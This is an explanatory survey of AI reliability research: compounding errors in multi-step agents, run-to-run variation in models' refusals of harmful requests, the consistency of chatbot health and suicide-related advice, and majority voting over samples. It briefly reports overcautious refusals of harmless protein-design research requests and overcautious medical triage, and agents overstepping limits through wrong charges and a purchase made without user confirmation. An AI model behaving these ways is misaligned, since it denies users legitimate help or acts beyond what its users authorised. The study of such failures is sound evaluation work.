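Rabanser and colleagues average three dimensions to get an overall reliability score. They leave safety out because rare disasters would hardly change the average. Suppose an agent does grave harm in 1% of tasks and none in the rest, which gives it a safety score of 0.99 under their formula. If it scores 0.80 on each of the other three dimensions, including safety would raise its overall score from 0.80 to about 0.85, making it look more reliable despite the grave harm. In the τ-bench tasks, the most common violations were wrong charges and refunds. Rabanser and colleagues also mention a real case in which OpenAI's Operator agent bought something without the user's confirmation.

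### Twenty steps at 95%

Small error rates add up when a task has many steps. Suppose an agent gets each step right 95% of the time, the steps are independent, and one uncorrected error spoils the task. Its chance of completing 20 steps is

$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$$

If the agent corrects a share $r$ of its errors before they spoil anything, the chance becomes

$$(0.95 + 0.05r)^{20}$$

The table applies this formula to recovery rates from the studies above and to the rate needed for 95% success over the whole task.

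| Share of errors corrected | Where the rate comes from | Chance of completing 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | No recovery | 36% |
| 16% | GPT-6.1-sol without help, Dokme and colleagues | 42% |
| 32.8% | Web tasks, Duan and colleagues | 50% |
| 54.8% | Desktop tasks, Duan and colleagues | 63% |
| 65.9% | Claude Sonnet 4.5 on desktop tasks, Duan and colleagues | 71% |
| 95% | Invented | 95% |

These are illustrations, not forecasts for the agents in the studies, which had different error rates and definitions of recovery. The formula also assumes that a corrected error has no lasting effect, but Duan and colleagues found that agents still failed to complete the task in 40% of the runs in which they corrected every error.

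Irreversible errors limit how much recovery can help. If the agent makes an error on 5% of steps and corrects all but the one in five that are irreversible, each step still has a 1% chance of spoiling the task. Over 20 steps, the chance of success is about 82%. Voting on each step before taking it might prevent some of these errors.

Assuming that steps are independent can underestimate how often an agent completes a task. Suppose an agent never errs on half of its 20-step tasks and gets 90% of steps right on the other half. It still averages 95% per step, but it completes about 56% of the tasks, not the 36% expected if steps were independent. On the harder half, it completes only 12%.

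Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan think that when an agent acts alone and the stakes are high, unpredictable failures would stop mattering only at an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999%. To reach even 99.9% on a 20-step task, an agent that can't recover from mistakes would have to get each step right 99.995% of the time. They think an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks may be a useful assistant if a person reviews its work before it takes effect, but they would not accept the same agent working unsupervised.

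## Whether refusals change from run to run

A model may refuse a harmful request, help with part of it or help fully. If its response varies between runs, a tester who sends the request once may record a refusal for something the model sometimes helps with. The first few tokens largely determine whether a model refuses. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) reports that training on stock refusal statements concentrates probability on fewer choices for the first token.

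### Twenty responses to each request

In *The Instability of Safety*, which first appeared in December 2025, Larsen (2026) measured how often small open models change their response to the same request. Each of four models, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, responded to 876 harmful requests from two standard safety tests, AdvBench and HarmBench. The models received every request 20 times, five times at each of four temperatures from 0 to 1. Another language model labelled each of the 70,080 responses as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance.

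The *Safety Stability Index* (SSI) of a request is the share of its responses that have the most common label:

$$\mathrm{SSI} = \frac{\max_c n_c}{N}$$

Here $n_c$ is the number of responses with label $c$, and $N$ is the total number of responses. One request for copyrighted material got 2 refusals, 11 partial answers and 7 full answers, so its index is 11/20, or 0.55. Larsen calls a request unstable if its index is below 0.8.

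Like the consistency score for agents, the index measures agreement, not safety. Gemma 3 12B had the highest average index of the four models, 0.965, but refused least often. Qwen3-8B refused most often and tied for the lowest index, 0.938.

A request counts as a flip if any of its responses has a different label from the others.

| Model | Flips over all 20 runs | Flips over five runs at temperature 0 | Flips over five runs at temperature 1 | Share of responses that were refusals |
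|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 18.4% | 4.9% | 12.6% | 78.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 9.2% | 22.8% | 81.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.3% | 5.1% | 23.6% | 79.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 27.7% | 12.0% | 18.4% | 92.5% |

These rates depend on the number of runs. If a request gets an unusual response 5% of the time, five runs have a 23% chance of showing it at least once, and 20 runs have a 64% chance. The first column also mixes temperatures, which a user would not normally do. The flips at temperature zero come partly from the rounding differences that make greedy decoding vary on ordinary servers.

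The average index at a fixed temperature is more informative for someone who sees only one response. It fell from 0.977 at temperature 0 to 0.942 at temperature 1, so a single response's label differed from the most common label for its request about 2% of the time at temperature 0 and 6% at temperature 1. These averages combine many requests whose labels never changed with a few whose labels changed often.

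A higher temperature made the responses less consistent but did not make full compliance more common. Full compliance was rarest at temperature 1, possibly because some responses were too incoherent to help with the request.

### What changes in a flip

Many flips involve partial answers. On average across the four models, 24.9% of requests flipped. When Larsen counted partial answers as compliance, 17.8% did, and when they counted as refusals, 11.4% did. From these three figures it is possible to work out which labels each group of requests received:

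- 13.5% of all requests got a mixture of refusals and partial answers, but never full compliance.
- 7.1% got a mixture of partial and full answers, but never a refusal.
- 4.3% got at least one refusal and at least one fully compliant answer.

Only the last group, about 38 of the 876 requests, fits the usual picture of a model that refuses on one run and complies on the next. The other flips can still matter, since a partial answer to a dangerous request may contain enough to do harm.

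Stability also varied widely with the subject of the request. Larsen sorted the requests by keyword and found that the 112 about copyright were by far the least stable, with an average index of 0.568. Requests about misinformation averaged 0.822 and those about hacking 0.862. Self-harm requests were the most stable, at 0.990. The models' safety training may leave it unclear whether reproducing a copyrighted passage counts as harm, while it probably covers self-harm more clearly.

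The exact category figures are doubtful, because the paper does not state which models they cover and they do not fit its totals. Its percentages imply about 132 unstable requests in copyright, hacking and misinformation together, but the highest total it reports for any model, across all categories, is about 125. Copyright probably does belong at the bottom, because it is so far below the other categories. The self-harm result is based on only 15 requests, none of them unstable. Even if 10% of such requests were unstable, a sample of 15 would contain none about one time in five. These requests were also for harmful material, so the result is weak evidence of how models respond to people in a suicidal crisis.

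Each model's responses were less stable on the requests it complied with more often, which Larsen takes as a sign that models are inconsistent on borderline requests. Part of this pattern is arithmetic, because if a model refuses most requests every time, nearly any request with a few compliant responses will have a lower stability index than the rest.

Some flips come from the judge. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled all the responses, and Llama 3.1 70B also labelled those from two models as a check. The two judges agreed on 89.1% of these. The flip rate was 17.5% among the responses on which they agreed and 26.8% among all responses from those two models. Removing disagreements also removes responses that really were borderline, so this drop doesn't measure the judges' errors.

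At temperature zero, Qwen 2.5 gave exactly the same text on all five runs for 154 requests, but the Claude judge labeled 9 of them inconsistently, so at least 9 of the model's 81 flips at that temperature were false. If the judge was equally inconsistent on the other requests, its inconsistency would account for about 51 of the 81 flips. For Llama, the same problem affected only 1 of 643 requests, so nearly all of its flips at temperature zero reflect differences in the text.

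### Failure rates and switching

A model can fail often without changing its response to any one request. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, treats each response as an independent trial that fails with probability $p$. The number of failures $k$ in $N$ responses then follows the binomial distribution:

$$P(k) = \binom{N}{k} p^k (1-p)^{N-k}$$

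Under this model, at a failure rate of 5.5%, the expected number of failures in 100,000 responses is about 5,500. But a tester who took three responses to one request would see no failures 84% of the time.

The 5.5% comes from a calibration experiment in which Gemma 3N E4B, a small Google model, answered each request 100 times at each temperature. It failed in about 5.5% of responses at temperature 0, 6.8% at 0.7 and 7.6% at 1. Broadwater then compared Gemma with GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen 2.5 7B on a separate set of requests.

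*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026), the fuller account of this work, shows that the failure rate did not always rise with temperature. Between temperatures 0 and 0.8, it hardly changed for three of the four models and fell from about 8% to 3% for GPT-OSS-20B.

The definition of failure is also broad, covering garbled text and any response to a harmful request that lacks an explicit refusal, even if the response gives no harmful help. At temperature zero, 19.5% of Gemma's responses to about 90 requests counted as failures, but the judge labelled only 5.4% as harmful. For GPT-OSS-20B, the figures were 7.8% and 1.3%, and most of the difference was garbled text. Greedy decoding tends to produce repetition, which may be why GPT-OSS-20B did better at higher temperatures.

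A failure rate, like an average accuracy, doesn't show how often the outcome changes between runs of the same request. Suppose the failure rate is $p = 10\%$. If every request fails on one run in ten, two runs of the same request have different outcomes with probability $2p(1-p)$, or 18%. But the rate is also 10% if a tenth of the requests fail every time and the rest never fail, and then no outcome changes between runs.

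Broadwater's results suggest that, at temperature zero, failures mostly recurred on the same requests. With three responses per request, the average failure rate across the four models was 14.4%. If every request had that same rate, about 63% of the combinations of request and model would have had no failures:

$$(1-0.144)^3 \approx 0.63$$

If the same requests had failed every time, the share would have been 85.6%, but it was 81.7%. The combinations with at least one failure therefore failed on about 79% of their runs. Broadwater reports that some requests alternated between refusal and compliance, but does not count them.

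### Testing each request once

Most safety tests use one response per request, or only a few. For Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen found that a single response matched the most common label for its request 92.5% of the time across all temperatures. The rate was 98.7% at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. Taking the majority of three responses at temperature 1 raised the rate to 94.8%. The single-response rates equal the average stability index, because the index is the chance that a response has the most common label for its request.

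An evaluator who uses one response can therefore be wrong about a particular request. The model's overall refusal rate changes much less, because requests that switch from refusal to answer offset those that switch the other way, as opposite changes do in test scores. With 90.3% agreement on 876 requests, the standard deviation of the overall refusal rate due to sampling should be no more than about one percentage point, if the requests vary independently.

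*Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) repeated a safety test with greedy decoding and found that between 1.0% and 4.3% of the verdicts changed. The changes nearly cancelled out in the totals, but one summary measure still moved by as much as 0.06 between runs.

This counts against Broadwater's conclusion that tests with few samples systematically underestimate how often models fail. Sampling one response per request gives the correct failure rate on average. Sampling more responses makes the estimate more precise without tending to raise it, although it does increase the share of requests with at least one failure.

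Gemma's results in one of the study's main comparisons also seem hard to reconcile. The model scored 0.978 out of 1 when it gave three responses per request, and it failed 19.5% of the time over 100 responses. The score gives half a point to a response without an explicit refusal, but by the same rule the 100 responses would score only about 0.88. The requests and the temperature were the same, and three responses to each of 90 requests are too many for chance to explain the gap. Something other than the number of samples must have differed, perhaps the scoring.

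Single responses work much less well for finding out whether a model will *ever* give a harmful answer, as Angell and colleagues showed by taking 10,000 samples per request. They are also not enough to certify individual requests as safe. Larsen recommends taking at least three samples per request, or more at high temperatures, and reporting stability alongside the refusal rate.

### Newer models

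There is little evidence on how often the frontier models of 2026 change their refusals when given the same request again. Larsen tested no model above 12 billion parameters, and the best-known model in Broadwater's study, GPT-4o, dates from 2024.

The best data on newer models come from *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026), which tested 19 models in May 2026 on requests about protein design. Each model received each request five times at a temperature of 0.7. On 15 clearly harmful requests, four Claude models, GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.6 and Grok 4.20 each refused in all 75 runs, and Gemini 3.1 Pro refused in 72.

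The remaining models refused between 1 and 67 times. DeepSeek V3.2 and Mistral Large 3 each refused only once in 75 runs, so they were highly consistent but almost always unsafe.

Weidener and colleagues do not report how many of these requests got mixed responses, but the refusal totals give a minimum. A model that refused each request on either all five runs or none would have a total divisible by five. Eleven of the twelve models with fewer than 75 refusals have totals that are not divisible by five, so each must have refused at least one request on some runs but not others, unless the software that identified refusals made a mistake.

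The results for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 suggest much steadier behaviour. On the 141 requests in the main test, which ranged from harmless to potentially dangerous, the two versions differed on only 6 of 703 matched runs. If the runs are independent, repeated runs of the same version would differ no more often than this on average, so they would have switched between refusing and answering less than 1% of the time. Updating from Opus 4.6 to 4.7 had a much larger effect. Opus 4.7 refused on 112 runs where Opus 4.6 had answered, and answered on one where Opus 4.6 had refused.

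This steadiness may come from content filters rather than the model itself. All of Claude's refusals of the clearly harmful requests came from a filter on Anthropic's service. Similarly, Wintermute and colleagues (2026) tested 16 combinations of models and agent software on biology tasks and found that most refusals came from the providers' filters, before the agent had begun to reason. When a filter stops a request that early, the model's choice of tokens doesn't affect the refusal.

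A filter can still be sensitive to wording. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on choices between a sure option and a gamble. In one task, the model's safety filter refused 89% of calls when the gamble came first and 1% when the sure option did. A tester who repeated only one version would get fairly consistent results and could miss the effect of the order.

*Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (Gondil, 2026) also doesn't separate the effect of wording from that of random sampling. Given three wordings of each of 300 requests, GPT-5.2 was consistent on 75% of the requests, compared with 87% to 89% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5. Gondil also concludes that models almost never refuse the same request about half the time. But with three responses per request, the measured refusal rate can only be zero, one-third, two-thirds or one, so the method would hardly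 ever detect such a request.

### What an ordinary user may see

Most people never send the kinds of requests used in these tests. They are more likely to notice inconsistent refusals when they ask about something sensitive but legitimate.

*Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) reports repeated runs of a prompt that asked models to score a piece of ethnonationalist pseudo-science as if it were an ordinary scientific claim. GPT-5.1 Chat refused on 6 of 20 runs and, in a later test, on 3 of 20, a difference small enough to be chance. Its successor, GPT-5.2 Chat, never refused in 20 runs. If GPT-5.1 Chat's true refusal rate was 30%, two people who each sent it the prompt had a 42% chance that one would get a refusal and the other a score.

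Consistent refusals can cause trouble for ordinary users too. In the protein-design test, Opus 4.7 refused in 76.6% of its responses to harmless research requests, and GPT-5.5 refused in 57.9%. A researcher who is refused at least knows that the model has not helped, while someone who receives a score for the pseudo-science can't tell from it that the model sometimes declines to give one.

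## Whether people asking for health advice get different answers

A person who asks a chatbot whether to see a doctor about a pain usually reads one answer and may act on it within the hour. If the advice varies from run to run, two people with the same symptoms may do different things, and one of them may come to harm. Several research groups have sent chatbots the same health questions many times and compared the answers, but they did not track what real users did after reading them.

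### Whether to see a doctor

*Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice* (Kopka, He and Feufel, 2026) tested 22 OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.2, on 45 real cases in which people had described their symptoms online and asked where to seek care. Each model had to choose between emergency care, a visit to a doctor within days, and self-care at home. Two physicians had agreed that 2 of the cases called for emergency care, 30 for a doctor and 13 for self-care. Each model answered every case ten times at a temperature of 1, for a total of 9,900 answers.

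The best model, o1-mini, gave the right advice 74% of the time and the worst, GPT-4.1 nano, 44%. Newer models were not more accurate overall. Most mistakes were overcautious, and 70% of them concerned people who could have stayed at home.

To measure how well each model agreed with itself, Kopka and colleagues used *Cohen's kappa*:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is how often the runs agree and $p_e$ is how often they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Kappa ranged from 0.65 for GPT-5 with reasoning to 0.97 for GPT-4.5, with no clear trend over time.

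The number of cases that got a mixture of right and wrong advice also varied widely. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave mixed advice on 5 of the 45 cases (11%), and o4-mini-high, a later reasoning model, did so on 20 (44%). The later model's result looks worse on its own than it does alongside the other columns of the table.

| Model | Right on all ten runs | Right on some runs | Never right | Wrong answers that came from cases it never got right |
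|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 18 cases | 5 cases | 22 cases | 220 of 247 (89%) |
| o4-mini-high | 21 cases | 20 cases | 4 cases | 40 of 140 (29%) |

The newer model mostly replaced errors that recurred on every run with errors that appeared on only some runs. Its accuracy rose from 45% to 69%, but it answered only three more cases correctly on every run. On the 20 cases it answered correctly on only some runs, 100 of its 200 answers were right, so people asking about those cases would get the right advice half the time on average.

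Some of the answers that vary by chance could do harm. In 44 of its 450 answers, o4-mini-high recommended less urgent care than the physicians did. It identified both emergencies every time, so all 44 must have recommended staying at home to someone who needed a doctor. That is about 15% of its answers to the 30 cases in which a doctor's visit was right.

### Steady because it is cautious

GPT-5.2 without reasoning had a kappa of 0.93, so someone who asked it twice would nearly always get the same advice. A follow-up study, *Increasing Large Language Model Accuracy for Care-Seeking Advice* (Kopka and Feufel, 2026), suggests why. It ran ten models on the same 45 cases, again ten times each. With an ordinary prompt, GPT-5.2 without reasoning never recommended self-care to the 13 people who could have stayed at home. It got 18 of the 45 cases wrong on every run, and these account for 180 of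 its 190 wrong answers.

A model that has in effect dropped one of its three options has fewer ways to give inconsistent answers. GPT-4.1 did this too, with a kappa of 0.96 and no correct self-care advice. When Kopka and Feufel told it to compare each case with familiar ones and think through the consequences of its advice, it correctly identified 44% of the self-care cases. Its overall accuracy rose from 64% to 73%, but its answers became less consistent, with kappa falling to 0.78.

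GPT-5.2's mistakes mostly send people to a doctor they don't need. Asking again would not correct them, which supports the view that repeatable errors are the greater danger. Unnecessary visits waste time and money, and Kopka and colleagues note that they can crowd emergency departments and feed health anxiety, but they are usually less harmful than missing a serious illness. The less consistent o4-mini-high made fewer errors, but more of them risked missing a serious illness.

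### The emergency that GPT-5 sometimes missed

Every model except GPT-5 recognised both emergencies on every run. GPT-5 recognised them on 18 of 20 runs without reasoning and on 17 of 20 with it.

No model missed the first of the two emergency cases, and all five of GPT-5's misses came from the second. Its advice for that patient was too mild in two of ten runs without reasoning and three of ten with it. Misses on a single case don't show that GPT-5 misses 10% to 15% of emergencies. Even for this patient the rate is uncertain, since three misses in ten runs are compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 65%.

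This is still the clearest example in these studies of a dangerous answer that depends on the run. GPT-5 would have given most people with those symptoms the right advice, but it would have told a minority that they could wait. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 recognised both cases every time, but two cases are far too few to show that they would do so for emergencies in general. The wording of the instructions can also matter. GPT-4.1 recognised both emergencies on all 20 runs with the ordinary prompt, but on only 16 when Kopka and Feufel told it to question its first interpretation and consider others.

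### Four ways to combine ten answers

Kopka and colleagues also combined the ten answers to each case into one and calculated how the accuracy changed, averaged over the 22 models. One of their four methods counted a case as solved if any of the ten runs was right, which raised accuracy by 9 percentage points. Nobody could use this method to get advice, because it requires knowing the right answer. The other three are usable:

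| Rule | Average change in accuracy | Range across models | Result if nine runs advise emergency care and one advises a doctor's visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common advice | −0.2 points | −5 to +4 | Emergency care |
| Most urgent advice | −6 points | −19 to 0 | Emergency care |
| Least urgent advice | +4 points | −0.2 to +12 | Doctor's visit |

Taking the majority answer across runs hardly helped, because the models leaned towards too much caution on most runs. Taking the most urgent answer made them even more overcautious. Taking the least urgent answer corrected some of the overcaution and raised o4-mini-high's accuracy on self-care cases from 48% to 77%.

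The most accurate rule could also be the least safe. Suppose a model recognises a certain emergency on 90% of runs. A person who reads one answer has a 10% chance of getting advice that is too mild. If the person asks ten times and follows the least urgent advice, all ten runs must recognise the emergency, and the chance of that is

$$0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$$

The risk of missing the emergency rises from 10% to 65%. If the person follows the most urgent advice instead, the risk almost disappears.

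GPT-5 sometimes missed one emergency. In both settings, the least urgent of its ten answers to that case was too mild, so the rule of taking the least urgent answer would have missed the emergency, but the other two rules would have caught it.

Accuracy obscures the danger because it counts every case equally. Each of the 45 cases counts for 2.2 percentage points, so a rule that spares two healthy people a visit to the doctor but sends one emergency patient home gains 2.2 points. The self-care cases alone would produce about the whole average gain of 4 points, since they make up 13 of the 45 cases and accuracy on them rose by 14 points. The set included only two emergencies, so the rule had almost no opportunity to lose points for missing one.

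Kopka and colleagues advise users not to apply the rule themselves, since it could miss emergencies "with fatal consequences". They think developers might build a similar rule into a model after clinical testing.

### Questions about suicide

In August 2025, Ryan McBain of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, and his colleagues published a study of how three chatbots respond to questions about suicide. News coverage, such as Psychiatric News' *Chatbots Offer Inconsistent Answers to Suicide-Related Queries* (2025), described the responses as inconsistent. Most of the inconsistency was between different questions and different chatbots, although readers could easily take the coverage to mean that a chatbot changes its response when someone asks the same question again.

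Thirteen clinicians rated 30 questions by the risk that someone could use a direct answer to attempt suicide. According to 404 Media's *ChatGPT Answered 'High Risk' Questions About Suicide, New Study Finds*, researchers sent each question 100 times to GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro in October 2024. They called a response direct if it gave specific information on the question, and indirect if it declined or deflected. A direct response can be appropriate, such as when a low-risk question asks for online resources for a person with suicidal thoughts.

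None of the three chatbots answered a very-high-risk question directly. On the high-risk questions, ChatGPT gave direct answers 78% of the time, Claude 69% and Gemini 20%. Live Science's *'Extremely alarming': ChatGPT and Gemini respond to high-risk questions about suicide* adds that ChatGPT's direct answers all came from four questions, Claude's from four and Gemini's from one, so the 78% figure doesn't mean that ChatGPT wavered on every question.

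Each chatbot gave 100 responses to each of the five high-risk questions. About 390 of ChatGPT's 500 responses were direct. These all came from four questions, which averaged 97 or 98 direct responses out of 100 and must each have had at least 88. ChatGPT never answered the fifth question directly. Gemini answered only one question directly, and must have done so in at least 98 of 100 runs. Claude answered four questions directly in an average of about 86 of 100 runs, which leaves more room for changes between runs.

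The products differed much more. In a review of the research, *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, Elbarbary, Alfudoul and colleagues (2026) report that Claude's odds of answering directly were twice ChatGPT's, and Gemini's were less than a tenth of ChatGPT's. Describing the result in a statement quoted by Euronews (2025), McBain spoke of variability in responses to questions of intermediate risk and "from one chatbot platform to another". According to Live Science, however, he and his colleagues also observed contradictory answers to the same question.

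### The same questions, newer models

Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) repeated the test in *Beyond Simulations* with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, again running each question 100 times. Most of these researchers work for Slingshot AI and had an interest in the result, because the comparison included the company's mental-health chatbot, Ash, which did better than the OpenAI models.

GPT-5 never answered any of the six very-high-risk questions directly, and GPT-5.2 did so once in 600 runs. GPT-5.1 did so 82 times, and 81 of these were responses to a single question. A tester who sent GPT-5.1 that question once would have had a 19% chance of seeing it decline and might have recorded it as safe. Two people who each asked once would have received different kinds of response 31% of the time:

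$$2 \times 0.81 \times 0.19 \approx 0.31$$

The change between versions was even larger. The rate on this question went from zero to 81% and back to 1% or less over three successive models, and a ChatGPT user might not have noticed the updates.

McBain and several of his original colleagues returned to the 30 questions in March 2026. *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps* (Cantor, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports 100 runs of each question in five chatbots, through both the web apps that ordinary people use and the programming interfaces that developers use. It gives the number of direct responses for every question, so readers can separate changes between runs from other differences.

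The table gives the chance that two runs on the same question differ, averaged over each app's questions. For a question with a share $p$ of direct responses, this chance is $2p(1-p)$.

| App | Questions with both kinds of response, out of 30 | Chance that two runs differ, all 30 questions | Chance that two runs differ, five high-risk questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.3) | 15 | 12% | 32% |
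| Llama 4 Scout | 16 | 9% | 28% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 11 | 7% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8 | 5% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3 | 2% | 1% |

On average, two people who put the same question to the same app would get different kinds of response 7% of the time. That would rise to 18% if they used different apps, and to 47% for two responses picked at random from all the apps and questions. The kind of response again varies more between questions and apps than between runs, but the variation between runs is not negligible. If two ChatGPT users asked the same high-risk question, nearly a third of the time one would get a direct answer and the other a deflection.

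Some of this variation comes from labelling errors. GPT-4o mini labelled the responses, and it agreed with human reviewers on 96% of a sample and on 90% of the high-risk part. A question with three or four odd responses out of 100 may therefore have had no odd responses at all. But for 8 of ChatGPT's 15 mixed questions, the share of direct responses was between 18% and 75%, too far from 0% and 100% for labelling errors to explain.

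Claude's app was the most consistent, though not the most cautious. It answered three of the five high-risk questions directly in all 100 runs. An app can also be consistent in a way that fails people who need help. When a message reported suicidal thoughts and asked for advice, Grok's app never responded directly in 100 runs, while the Grok model responded directly every time through the programming interface. An indirect response may still include a helpline, so the app did not necessarily leave users without support.

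How users reach a model also mattered a great deal. Very-high-risk questions got direct answers in 4.6% of responses in the apps and 24.8% through the programming interfaces. Claude answered one of these questions on every run through the interface and on none in the app. Someone using another company's service built on the same model may therefore get a different response from someone using the official app, even if the service and the app each respond the same way every time.

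### Lungs, allergies and medical errors

In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026) used more recent chatbots and had physicians judge the full text of the advice. They asked ChatGPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 the same 150 questions about breathing problems twice in July 2026, about ten days apart. They counted two answers as consistent if a patient would probably do the same thing after reading either.

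ChatGPT gave consistent answers to 94.0% of the questions, Gemini to 89.3% and Grok to 84.7%. Outright contradictions were rare, occurring on one question for ChatGPT, three for Gemini and five for Grok. The urgency of the advice changed by two or more levels on a five-level scale, or between emergency care and home or routine care, on two questions for ChatGPT, five for Gemini and eight for Grok.

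Xiao and colleagues warn that two consistent answers can both be unsafe, and their figures suggest this was common. In the first round, 18 of ChatGPT's answers, 28 of Gemini's and 39 of Grok's were clinically unacceptable. Judging by the reported agreement between rounds, about 85% of ChatGPT's unacceptable answers and about three-quarters of the other two models' were unacceptable again in the second round.

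The share of repeated errors was higher still in a smaller study from France. Bérar, Allain and Bouvet (2026) wrote nine fictional cases about medical treatment for *Could ChatGPT and co. replace forensic experts?* and asked three chatbots from early 2025 whether the doctors had been at fault. Each chatbot judged each case five times. The verdict changed between runs in 5 of the 27 combinations of chatbot and case, mostly for the hardest cases.

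The chatbots disagreed with a panel of experts in 49 of the 135 answers. In 45 of these, the chatbot disagreed with the panel on all five runs. In one of the cases, a patient received amoxicillin despite a known allergy to it. ChatGPT identified the mistake on all five runs and Mistral's chatbot on four, but Gemini overlooked the allergy every time. Gemini's users would not have caught the mistake by repeating the question, though they probably would have by asking either of the other chatbots.

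Bérar and colleagues accept that a reasonable expert might have sided with the chatbots against the panel on one of the diagnoses. The study also used only nine cases, and its chatbots are now old.

### What makes the answers differ

These researchers labelled finished answers and did not trace any difference in advice to a particular token. Finding a forking token takes the kind of resampling that Bigelow and colleagues did with GPT-3.5. A single word may have caused GPT-5's milder advice on the emergency case, or the difference may have built up over many sentences, but the risk to the patient is the same in both cases.

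Some of the differences between answers in the apps may have causes other than sampling. Xiao and colleagues could see only the model name that each website displayed, and a company can change the model, its hidden instructions or its filters without telling users. They therefore do not attribute the differences between their two rounds to chance alone. Whether a person gets an answer can also depend on a web search. Cantor and colleagues give examples of indirect responses in which the chatbot reported that its search had found nothing useful.

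The two studies of care-seeking advice avoid most of these problems, because the researchers sent the requests directly to named models and completed all ten runs of each model in a single day. Kopka and Feufel also repeated part of their test at temperature zero, with GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5.2 without reasoning. Each model's answers were about as consistent as before, because they had already been fairly consistent at the normal temperature. Neither model became noticeably better at identifying when people could safely stay at home.

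## Whether taking several samples protects the user

In the tests of care-seeking advice, taking the most common of ten answers hardly changed accuracy. The same method has worked much better in mathematics. It relies on random mistakes leading to different answers, while correct solutions reach the same answer.

### How self-consistency works

In 2022, Wang and colleagues at Google named this method *self-consistency*. The prompt contains a few worked examples, which lead the model to write out its reasoning before it answers. The software then samples several complete solutions instead of decoding one greedily. Finally, it reads the final answer $a_i$ of each of the $m$ solutions, ignores the reasoning, and returns the answer that occurs most often:

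$$\hat a = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}(a_i = a)$$

The term in the sum is 1 if solution $i$ ends in the answer $a$ and 0 if it doesn't.

In one example, Henry stops 20 miles into a 60-mile bike trip and again 15 miles before the end, and the model has to find the distance between the stops. With greedy decoding, PaLM-540B subtracted only the first 20 miles and answered 40. Two sampled solutions reached the correct answer, 25. One subtracted both distances from 60, and the other worked out that the second stop came at mile 45 and subtracted 20.

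Voting over 40 samples raised PaLM-540B's accuracy on GSM8K by about 18 percentage points. It also raised accuracy on AQuA from 35.8% to 48.3%, and on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that need several facts, from 75.3% to 81.6%. A much weaker model, UL2, improved only from 4.1% to 7.3% on GSM8K. Most of the gains came from the first five or ten samples.

These results are for models from 2022 and compare voting with greedy decoding. A chat user usually reads one sampled answer, which may be slightly worse than a greedy one. On AQuA, UL2 scored 23.6% with greedy decoding and about 19.7% with a single sample, so voting may help chat users more than the published gains suggest.

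### When the favourite answer is wrong

Suppose a question has only two possible answers, and each of five independent samples is right with probability $p$. The vote is right if at least three samples are:

$$\sum_{j=3}^{5}\binom{5}{j}\,p^j(1-p)^{5-j}$$

At $p = 0.7$, the majority answer is correct with probability 0.837, so voting cuts the chance of a wrong answer from 30% to 16%. At $p = 0.4$, that probability is 0.317, so voting raises the chance of a wrong answer from 60% to 68%. Both effects grow with more votes.

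| Chance that one answer is right | Vote of 5 is right | Vote of 15 is right |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 70% | 84% | 95% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 32% | 21% |
| 20% | 6% | 0.4% |

Treating a vote as correct whenever any sample is right overestimates its benefit. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025), a paper on how errors build up in long outputs, gives a formula for independent samples that implies an error rate of $0.3^5$, or 0.2%, for five samples that are each wrong 30% of the time. That is the chance that all five are wrong, but three wrong answers are enough to lose the vote.

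The table assumes that all wrong answers agree. In open-ended problems, wrong answers often differ from each other, and *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) points out that the right answer can then win with less than half the votes, since it only has to be the most common one. If no two wrong answers ever matched, two right answers out of five would be enough, and voting would pick the right answer at least 66% of the time for a model that is right 40% of the time.

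A model's average accuracy doesn't determine whether taking several samples protects the user. If a model always answers half of a set of two-option questions correctly and has a 40% chance of being right on each of the others, its average accuracy is 70%. Taking the majority answer from five samples lowers that to 66%, because accuracy on the first half can't improve and accuracy on the second half falls.

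Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, found that voting helped on some questions and hurt on others in GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. Voting over 64 samples lowered Qwen2.5-7B's chance of success on 56.6% of the questions and Llama-3-8B's on 65.7%. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because the gains were larger than the losses. The chance of success fell by 47 percentage points on the worst-affected question and rose by as much as 66 or 70 on a few others. Bahuguna calls the losses widespread harm, but a question the model gets right on only 15% of runs can't lose more than 15 points. Someone with a single question from this set would be slightly better off with the vote, but would still probably get a wrong answer.

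Repeating the whole vote may not expose the mistake. In *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures* (2026), a study of models that plan workflows, Qwen3.5-9B chose the same wrong plan in separate rounds of voting on 24 of 25 tasks. Two different methods of generating plans also led Qwen to the same wrong plan on 14 of 15 tasks, but led GPT-4o mini to the same wrong plan on only 5 of 22.

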